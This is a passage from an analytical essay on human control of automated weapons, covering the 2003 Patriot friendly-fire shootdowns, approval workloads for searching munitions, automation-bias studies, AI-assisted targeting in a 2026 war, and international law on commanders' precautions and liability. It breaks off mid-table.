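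Both figures are correct, and they show why the automatic mode suited this war poorly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. A crew could reasonably have trusted almost every missile symbol on the screen. With nine missiles, the same trust was much more dangerous, even though the software was no worse. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that a "largely automatic" protocol would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

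The panel also found two problems that extended beyond Patriot. The first was that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former test director, said that joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. The second was that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest connection, to its battalion, was sometimes weak.

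### Authority without expertise

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns, because he had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence and had urged caution about the automatic mode, without success.

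His team traced the errors to decisions made long before the war. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not account for this. After 1991, the Patriot community taught crews to react quickly and engage early, "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the van and the battalion's command centre.

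Hawley quotes the Army's classified inquiry as calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The crew had formal authority to overrule the software. But operators who cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong have no basis for overruling it, so in practice the software is in control. Hawley therefore describes an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as effectively fully automated. He says officials often considered the requirement for "positive human control" satisfied by little more than having somebody at the console.

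In the Tornado case, the Army left the decision at the lowest level, as subsidiarity favours, but had not made sure that the crew could make it well.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley distinguishes expertise from training. He defines expertise as the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation, drawing on extensive technical and tactical knowledge. He cites research suggesting that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and complains that the Army's personnel system reassigns them before then. This standard is more demanding than certification, since a soldier can pass a course on normal engagements without ever having seen a false track.

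His explanation is persuasive, but he had a stake in it because the shootdowns vindicated his warnings. He does also criticise his own profession. When he reviewed 20 years of human-factors reports on Patriot, he found that his colleagues had concentrated on displays and controls and missed both the loss of effective human control and the need for expertise.

He is less convincing when he calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. The Army had known for years that its software misclassified aircraft and that its identification system was unreliable, so it had not tried as hard to prevent accidents as Perrow's term implies.

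### What the Army and Air Force changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took all engagement authority away from Patriot units, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley thinks this effectively made Patriot unusable, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask for approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the restriction was never tested against one. He wrote that similar restrictions were still in place as of 2017.

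Control moved up the chain of command, to a level that could prevent another friendly shootdown but probably could not stop a missile in time. That may have been sensible for a few weeks in which Iraq was firing very few missiles, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement against an enemy with hundreds of them.

Engineers also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a target. It has the same effect as keeping the launchers on standby, without the downside. It took the decision to engage from the software and returned it to the operators, so control did not move to a higher rank.

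A third change combined the two approaches. The Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the room from which an Aegis cruiser fights. If it worked, the centre's larger team, rather than two people in a van, would decide when to fire. The Army first had to show that the centre gave the team a better picture of the airspace and that the team could use it fast enough.

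In a 2006 test of the centre and new software, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The crews had not met the required standard before the test, so it was hard to tell whether the new arrangement or its users had failed. An Army evaluation concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the current standard provided. The Pentagon's chief tester, Michael Gilmore, reached much the same conclusion after a later test.

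Training improved less than equipment did. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the software's classifications, a real change from teaching them to trust it. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course built on deliberate practice and taught by expert operators, with positive results. Units could then obtain the stand-alone training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still too short and that operators still changed posts too soon.

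British recommendations focused on the aircraft and the airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircrew to check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. These measures would have left Patriot crews with fewer hard decisions.

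### Closer supervision or better crews

The Tornado shootdown offers some support for closer supervision. The Patriot crew was nearly isolated, and the British board thought better contact would have helped. A superior with a reliable picture of friendly flights could have told the crew that two Tornados were returning. But if the crew really had less than 10 seconds to react, he would have needed to warn them beforehand.

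The F/A-18 shootdown is much harder to explain as a lack of supervision. The battalion's command centre was in contact with its batteries, believed the same false report and issued the order that released the missile. Its staff seem to have treated agreement between the two batteries as independent confirmation, but both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. Suppose each had a 1% chance of reporting a missile that was not there. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases, but if the same cause misled both, this could happen almost once in 100 cases, and the second report would add very little evidence.

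A superior can catch such an error only if he has information that the crew lacks, such as the position of every friendly aircraft, and knows how the weapons under him are set. The tactical director outranked the crews but did not know that their batteries were in automatic mode. Even with good information, a supervisor may not act in time, as the Gettysburg shootdown showed.

Better training would have been only a partial remedy. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", but thought the content of their training was at fault. It had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered too little about Iraq's particular weapons or false alarms. A crew used to false alarms might have waited until the Tornado changed course, but waiting could have got them killed if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. Training also could not have repaired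 the Tornado's transponder or supplied the communications equipment the battery lacked.

Hawley wanted operators to have effective control and the expertise to use it, and found that nearly every change to the equipment also required new training. His recommendations therefore do not favour either remedy alone. On balance, the case supports relying on skilled crews more than sending each shot to a senior officer, because the battalion also erred and the Air Force's approval was too slow for missile defence. It also supports having higher levels do certain work in advance, since they were better placed to narrow the classification criteria, route aircraft away from the batteries, distribute identification codes and make sure everyone knew which mode was in use.

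### Patriot and the Autonomous Warfare Command

A week after Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, Tucker (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command would have earlier experience to draw on, including experience with Patriot. Patriot is relevant because the planned command is to procure weapons and prepare forces to use them, and many of Patriot's problems began at those stages.

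Hawley had already set out three requirements for using such systems prudently: users must accept that the software can be wrong, operators must have real expertise, and developers must be able to change a design based on what they learn. He complained that the Pentagon usually left serious testing until a weapon was nearly finished, when it was too late to change much. The short cycles of adaptation that Hegseth wants could meet the third requirement. They might also make the second harder to meet, because operators may have only just learned one version's weaknesses when the next arrives.

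The new command could also fix a bureaucratic problem that held back Patriot's reforms. After the 2006 test, the Army's independent evaluator could require a plan to correct faulty equipment, but believed it had no authority to require one for inadequate training, because other commands were responsible for training. The "service-like authorities" that Hegseth has promised the new command would cover both. If the command gets them, its commander could hold back a software update until crews had passed a test on it.

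## How much a supervisor can control

When a weapon hits the wrong target, a common response is to require approval from someone more senior. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for example, the Army's batteries needed an Air Force controlling authority to approve every shot. Such a rule gives the approver real control only if he meets four conditions:

- He can see the situation, including anything that has changed since the last report.
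- He understands the system well enough to know when it is likely to be wrong.
- He has time to think before the answer is due.
- He can stop the attack if he decides against it.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a similar but longer list by Schwarz, which also requires the system to be predictable and well tested. A supervisor who fails any one of the four conditions may control very little. If he met each condition in 90% of cases, independently of the others, he would meet all four in only about 66%.

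### What a more senior approver can add

A division headquarters usually knows more than a brigade about the wider campaign, such as where neighbouring units are, but less about the target. It may or may not have someone who understands the software. It nearly always has less time to decide, because the request has to reach it and the answer has to get back.

A second approver also has to catch mistakes that the first one missed. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and a brigade operator rejects 15 of the wrong ones and approves everything else. A division officer who checks the remaining 985 for a minute each will spend more than 16 hours looking for five mistakes. If he has only the operator's video, he will probably miss them too, because they are the five that looked most like tanks. If he also has a map of friendly vehicles, and three of the five are friendly,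 he can catch those three, but so could the brigade if the division sent it the map.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is more useful than a second signature, although an analyst who looks at the same blurred image may make the same mistake as the software. The bill is less strict about who approves an attack. It would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and oversight could mean little more than watching.

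### One approver and many weapons

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to calculate. Suppose one officer must approve every attack by a group of searching munitions. Each munition sends him a request every ten minutes on average, and he takes an average of one minute to answer it. He rejects many requests, and the brigade replaces any munition that attacks.

With eight munitions, he receives 0.8 requests a minute and is busy 80% of the time. If the requests came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly a minute, none would have to wait. In practice, some arrive together and some take longer than others. If both arrivals and review times are random in the way that queueing theory usually assumes, then:

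Mean wait = share of time busy ÷ (reviews per minute − requests per minute) = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 minutes

The review adds another minute. A tank driving at 30 km/h covers 2 km during the four-minute wait alone. About 11% of requests wait more than ten minutes.

| Munitions | Share of time the approver is busy | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
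| 8 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 12 | Would need 120% | Grows without limit |

Adding a ninth munition more than doubles the wait, so an officer who seems to be coping well may be close to failing. With 12 munitions, requests arrive faster than he can answer them, and the backlog grows by about 12 requests an hour while the munitions keep sending them.

A force could prevent an endless backlog by making each munition stop searching until it gets an answer, but the munitions would then circle idly while they waited. If one officer answered requests from 30 munitions, each would wait about 20 minutes for every answer, most of a 30-minute flight.

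The officer is more likely to speed up. To bring the mean wait with 12 munitions back to four minutes, he would have to cut his average review from 60 seconds to about 42. He would still approve every attack, but with less thought. A July essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) imagines a more extreme case, in which an operator under fire, awake for 18 hours, has seconds to confirm what the software found. The essay argues that his click "may reassure the public" but may also become a ritual. Like Deveraux, it suggests that a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when he sets the mission's limits.

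### Extra approvers and exception-only review

Suppose the 12 munitions belong to three battalions, each with four munitions and its own approver. Each approver is busy 40% of the time, and requests wait 40 seconds on average. After a near miss, the division commander gives all the approvals to one senior officer. That officer now has the impossible workload in the table's last row, although the number of munitions is the same. Senior officers also have other duties, and if he can spend only half his time on approvals, he will reach his limit with five munitions.

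The bottleneck is the number of approvers, not their rank. If three officers at the division shared one queue, the average wait for an officer would fall to about 5 seconds, because whoever was free could take the next request. This is a fairly good argument for centralising approval if the division's officers work as fast as the battalions' own. If they don't know the ground and need two minutes per request, the average time from request to answer rises to more than four minutes, compared with 1 minute 40 seconds in the battalions.

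Another option is to have the munitions refer only doubtful cases and attack the rest without asking. Suppose they refer one case in four. The results for all 12 munitions would then be:

| Arrangement | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|
| Three battalion approvers with four munitions each | 40 seconds |
| One division approver | Grows without limit |
| Two division approvers sharing a queue | 34 seconds |
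| Three division approvers sharing a queue | 5 seconds |
| The same three, needing two minutes per review | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| One approver, doubtful cases only, one minute each | 26 seconds |
| One approver, doubtful cases only, three minutes each | 27 minutes |

As the last two rows show, reducing the requests by three quarters may not reduce the work by nearly as much, because doubtful cases take the longest to judge.

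Exception-only review also relies on the software to flag doubtful cases. If it classifies tractors as tanks with high confidence, it will never refer those targets for review. Nobody approves the other three quarters of the attacks, which makes the munition an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A force might accept that over an empty plain, but near a village it would do better to launch fewer munitions or add approvers.

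### Experiments on automation bias

An officer with plenty of time can still defer too readily to the software. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

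After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

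Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after advice from an algorithm, at a rate of 25%. The rate was 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

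Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because good advice should lead people to change wrong answers to right ones. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can do no better than guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested program. He would make a useless supervisor, but training him to distrust software wouldn't help, because he still couldn't tell the aircraft apart.

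Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

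| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported rate of rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, whereas the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, but they cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

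The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of every nine rounds, which gives about 1,560 rounds with advice. They count 1,592, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, a participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% should therefore not be read as evidence that people refuse nearly half of the good advice they get.

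Both experiments tested decision support, not weapons. They apply fairly directly to the target-ranking program at brigade headquarters, whose operator also receives a recommendation and accepts or rejects it. They are less informative about a person supervising a munition in flight, who may have to notice a problem without being alerted to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of that kind. Also, no one in either experiment had to work through a queue after a night without sleep.

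Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. A force could give crews a reason to keep checking by inserting known false targets during training and telling them that it does so.

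### What makes officers trust AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint survey experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who might one day approve such systems. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge descriptions that combine several features at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko explains that he varied nine attributes, covering how a force uses the technology, with what results and under what oversight.

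For strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence that troops do not defer uncritically to machines.

Lushenko thinks the same attitudes probably apply to tactical uses, because these officers connect battlefield operations to strategic aims. This is plausible but uncertain, since he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the "war room". An officer who likes having a human check an AI-written assessment of an enemy's intentions when there are days to read it may feel differently about a human check that delays his air defences by 20 seconds.

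The survey measured what officers said they would trust, not how well they supervised. If human control makes a system seem more trustworthy, adding a senior approver could reassure a brigade without making its munitions safer. Officers who approve of human control may also mean different things by it. Lushenko acknowledged in a June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal that "human oversight" is hard to define, partly because some people argue that engineers can build the checks into the weapon.

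Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. It is also a problem for subsidiarity, because a brigade commander may read a general's approval as a sign that the weapon works when the general was relying on the brigade to be careful.

### Approving targets in the war with Iran

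Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and plan groups of strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to a moderator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

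On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members, held a hearing on whether decisions like these remain under human control. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses thought human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

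The hearing covered both autonomous targeting tools and decision-support software, but the uses of AI reported from Iran were decision support. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. That distinction is sound in principle, but it is much less clear when overloaded approvers accept every recommendation without checking it.

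The number of targets is not enough to tell whether that happened in Iran. At one minute each, 13,000 reviews would take one officer nine days without a break. If 100 officers shared them, each would have 130 targets and perhaps hours to review each one. The number of people involved would therefore be more informative than the number of strikes. Before the Iran war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, each person in the smaller one dealt with about 100 times as many.

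Approvers also need information that does not come from the program they are checking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) warned that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions on whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. If one program supplies both the target and the estimate of civilian harm, an approver may find the two consistent and still have no independent reason to believe either.

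An earlier decision sometimes matters more than the approval of a target. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to check targets generated by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. On their account, the people who set that level had more control over who became a target than the rushed operator described in the early reports.

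According to a statement published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, a human in the loop is not automatically a failsafe, and meaningful control requires training, certification, regular exercises and engineers embedded with military units. The statement's claim that a state that won't pay for these "has already delegated the decision to the machine" goes a little too far, since even a poorly trained officer can refuse to launch. But it is right that adding an approval step is not enough to create control.

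### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

A person making a decision on the scene can have time, experience and several sources of information and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

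Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible.

He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that it should only inform the decision. He argues that ground combat depends on judging intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier can weigh the child's behaviour and surroundings in a way that software matching patterns in pixels cannot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

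Ramos's argument is about autonomous weapons, but the incident involved no autonomous weapon or AI decision aid. As evidence about human error, it supports his conclusion rather weakly on its own. A sceptic could reply that if an experienced officer with elite troops makes such a mistake, software need not be perfect to do better. Answering that objection would require error rates for people and software in similar fighting, and one incident cannot provide them.

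The incident is better evidence about supervision. Everything Ramos knew was consistent, so if he had asked his company commander for permission, he would probably have received it after a delay. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed. Once the radio intercepts had led everyone to expect an approaching enemy, the snipers and the machine-gunners were both more likely to see movement as hostile. Software given the same reports would have had no contradiction to flag.

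A platoon leader on the spot can still order his men to stop as soon as he hears a panicked call on the radio, without waiting for a headquarters to understand it, and he can look again at a figure who does something unexpected. But he cannot see through smoke or over a ridge. A headquarters that knew exactly where every Ranger was might have prevented the shooting by sending Ramos that information while leaving the decision to him.

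## What the law requires of each level of command

Ramos told his commander that the decision to fire had been his. It is harder to say who decided when a munition searches for its own targets, because a division may have set the limits and a lieutenant may have ordered the launch before the software picked a vehicle. International law has rules on the precautions people must take in an attack, and separate rules on when a superior is guilty of his subordinates' crimes. A commander can break the rules on precautions without being guilty of a crime.

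### Article 57 and the declarations about rank

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions. Britain and France are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The United States still accepts many of its rules as customary law or as its own practice.

The article begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Paragraph 2(a) then addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must:

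- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack if they can expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Paragraph 2(b) requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Paragraph 2(c) requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Neither paragraph specifies who must act.

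The drafters identified people by what they do, so the article binds a lieutenant who decides on an attack just as it binds a general. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, some delegations feared this would place too heavy a burden on junior officers, but most wanted one rule that would also cover close combat. The commentary concludes that the high command must train junior officers well enough to make such decisions.

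When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that paragraph 2 created obligations only for commanders at battalion or group level and above. It withdrew the declaration in 2005. The limit made some sense, since a battalion commander has a staff, maps and time that a platoon leader lacks. But it fitted badly with subsidiarity, because the more decisions an army delegated to companies and platoons, the fewer of its decisions the paragraph would have governed.

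Other states concentrated on what a commander could know. Austria declared that a commander's decision must be judged on the information actually available at the time, and Germany ruled out judging commanders with hindsight. Britain referred to information from all sources "reasonably available" at the time, so one can still ask whether a commander should have requested more. Britain also declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so.

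These declarations matter when different levels hold different information. Suppose a division has a test report showing that a munition's software confuses tractors with tanks, while the platoon leader who launches the munition knows only that farmers are harvesting. Each could claim to have acted reasonably on what they knew. The British wording makes this defence harder, because either could have asked the other.

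### A platoon's launch under a division's limits

Suppose a division allows its platoons to send searching munitions against tanks in a 10 square km area of farmland for up to an hour at a time, and a platoon leader launches one. The division planned the attack, at least in part, and the platoon leader decided upon it, so the most natural reading of Article 57 is that it binds both.

| Duty | What the division can do | What the platoon leader can do |
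|---|---|---|
| Verify the targets | Check the software's error rates and the intelligence on enemy tanks | Look at the fields and recent drone video |
| Choose weapons and tactics | Choose the munition and set the outer limits | Shorten the search, wait, or use another weapon |
| Refrain from excessive harm | Weigh the expected harm from all the launches it permits | Weigh the expected harm from this launch |
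| Cancel or suspend | Order a halt, if it learns of a problem in time | Call the munition back, if it has a link |
| Warn civilians | Broadcast a general warning | Usually very little |

If the division never looked at the error rates, it cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the platoon leader gave the order. The platoon leader, in turn, cannot launch into fields full of tractors merely because the division's limits allow it. An operator who only enters the settings does not plan or decide on the attack, but must still refuse a clearly unlawful order.

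It is less clear what counts as the attack. If the whole launch is one attack, the platoon leader decided upon it. If each strike is a separate attack, nobody decided upon the strike on a particular vehicle or could verify that target beforehand. The difference is small for one munition searching one field, but much larger for a swarm that searches a valley all afternoon. The more strikes a force treats as one attack, the less its duty to verify targets applies to any particular vehicle.

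Losing the link creates a similar problem. On the British reading, the duty to cancel an attack applies only if somebody can stop it, so a force could avoid the duty by buying munitions without links. The duty to choose weapons carefully limits this, because a commander who had a linked version would need a reason, such as heavy jamming, to use the unlinked one.

Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that breaching these duties is not in itself an international crime. A breach can still make the state responsible. A general who set the limits too loosely may therefore have broken the law without committing a crime that an international prosecutor could charge.

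### What a superior must know, prevent and punish

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes he failed to prevent or punish. Spadaro, a lawyer at Utrecht University, identifies three elements common to the treaties and the statutes of international courts.

The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the material ability to prevent the crime, repress it or refer it to the authorities. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic, the trial judges at the International Criminal Court listed ten signs of such control, including the power to issue orders, discipline troops and withdraw them from the fighting. A formal title is not enough, and several levels of command can have effective control at once.

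A superior must also have known about the crime or had reason to. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that he "had reason to know". The International Criminal Court can convict a military commander who should have known, but it can convict a civilian superior only if he knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

Lastly, a commander is liable only if he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within his power. Before a crime, these could include training, orders and reports on whether attacks were lawful. Afterwards, he has to punish the offenders himself or pass the matter to someone who can. The law does not require him to do the impossible. The appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced in investigating troops in another country.

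### When no subordinate committed a crime

In the earlier calculation of searches over farmland, the munitions made four wrongful attacks on average in the longest search at harvest time. Suppose a division commander approves that search, and a platoon leader who honestly trusts the software launches the munitions and kills several farmers. The platoon leader did not intend to attack civilians or know that he would, so he has probably committed no war crime. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, so on Spadaro's reading the division commander is not liable under it, however careless he was in setting limits on the search.

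Buchan and Tsagourias have tried to close this gap by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. They argue that a commander can direct, limit and withdraw it, much as he can his troops. They also draw on the view of some lawyers that a superior can be liable even when his subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. They conclude that a commander can be liable for a weapon's wrongful act even though the weapon has no guilty mind.

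Spadaro replies that commanders direct and withdraw every kind of weapon, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. A commander cannot discipline a munition or send it to court, so he could never perform two of the duties the doctrine imposes. She also points out that human subordinates have an excuse only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. Her reading seems better, because the alternative could make a commander a war criminal over a software fault he could not have foreseen.

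The division commander could still be guilty of a crime of his own. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its appeals judges have interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty that the consequences would follow. If the munitions' mistakes are independent, an average of four wrongful attacks means about a 98% chance of at least one. A commander who knew this would be close to virtual certainty. With the original average of 0.4, the chance is only 33%, far short of that standard. Prosecutors would also have to show that foreseeing such mistakes amounts to intentionally attacking civilians, or that he knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The protocol's list of grave breaches may set a lower standard, since under the Red Cross commentary "wilfully" includes recklessness.

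Unfortunately, this makes a commander who never reads the test report harder to convict than one who reads it and takes the risk. Article 57 handles this case better because it requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

Spadaro argues that after the first accident both the superior and the operator are on notice, and that the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have fixed it. If the superior does nothing and an operator knowingly uses the faulty weapon in a way that amounts to a war crime, command responsibility can apply.

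Commanders can also face sanctions outside criminal law. The US Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg from command without having to establish a war crime. James Kraska, whom Spadaro cites, prefers the term "command accountability", which includes administrative measures as well as prosecution. Administrative measures can be used against an officer who set the limits carelessly, but only if his own armed forces are willing to use them.

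### Miller's definition of human control

In 2021, a US Army lawyer proposed using the same doctrine to define how much control the law requires. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, argued that "meaningful human control" should mean the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. The weapon's design would have to let commanders do three things:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
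2. limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
3. investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks along main roads and has a slightly higher false-positive rate than a human. The commander could keep it on stretches of road far from towns, launch it when traffic is light and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She could then save her helicopters, whose pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians, for the infantry in the towns. Closer to a town, she might need to add protected areas or a human supervisor. If she needs a supervisor to keep an attack lawful, she must also be able to have the weapon stop attacking when the enemy jams the link.

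The model assigns some work to particular levels. National commands would organise training before anyone used the weapon in combat. A high headquarters would probably investigate accidents, because a battalion would lack the experts. If a commander used the weapon badly because her superiors had overstated its reliability, her superiors could face discipline for failing to train her properly, but she could still be liable if she should have known better.

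This is more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it builds on duties that officers already know. But Spadaro's analysis reveals a weakness in its basis. Command responsibility concerns control over people, who can understand an order and fear punishment, whereas a weapon is a tool. A commander may have complete authority over the operator but very little idea what the munition will do. Spadaro does agree with Miller that commanders need to understand their weapons, and she derives this from the duty of constant care in Article 57.

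Miller's answer to the accountability problem is also too optimistic. He argues that a malfunction is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. But each major software update can introduce a new fault, and the same fault can surprise a second unit that was not told about the first accident. His argument works only if forces share accident reports quickly, for example through the mishap database Deveraux proposed. It also requires software whose decisions investigators can reconstruct. Miller accepts that without such software, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

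### The French constitutional argument

The French Defense Ethics Committee also gave a constitutional reason for renouncing LAWS, which it defines as weapons that can change their own operating rules. The French constitution makes the President head of the armed forces and puts the forces at the government's disposal. In a 2014 case about whether serving soldiers could hold local elected office, the Constitutional Council derived a principle of "necessary free disposal of the armed forces" from these provisions.

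The committee reasoned that the government can use its forces freely only if people who answer to it carry its orders to whoever applies the force. Software that rewrote its own rules on whom to attack would break this chain of command, because it would act on instructions that nobody in the chain had given.

The council developed the principle to justify restrictions on soldiers' rights, so the committee was extending it by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since a government does not really have a force at its disposal if part of that force can choose its own targets. But the principle does little to show which rank should set the munition's limits, because the chain of command is unbroken whether a general or a lieutenant sets them. The principle also cannot require constant contact, because it would then be unconstitutional for a submarine to keep operating after losing its radio.

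Under this argument, a weapon must therefore stay within its framework, but the government and its commanders may make that framework as loose as the rest of the law allows.

### A high default with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, would take much of that freedom away. They propose that states agree on a high level of human control for all weapons, and allow less only for particular weapons and uses that they have jointly approved. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

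| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as for targets planned in advance or in a desert without civilians |
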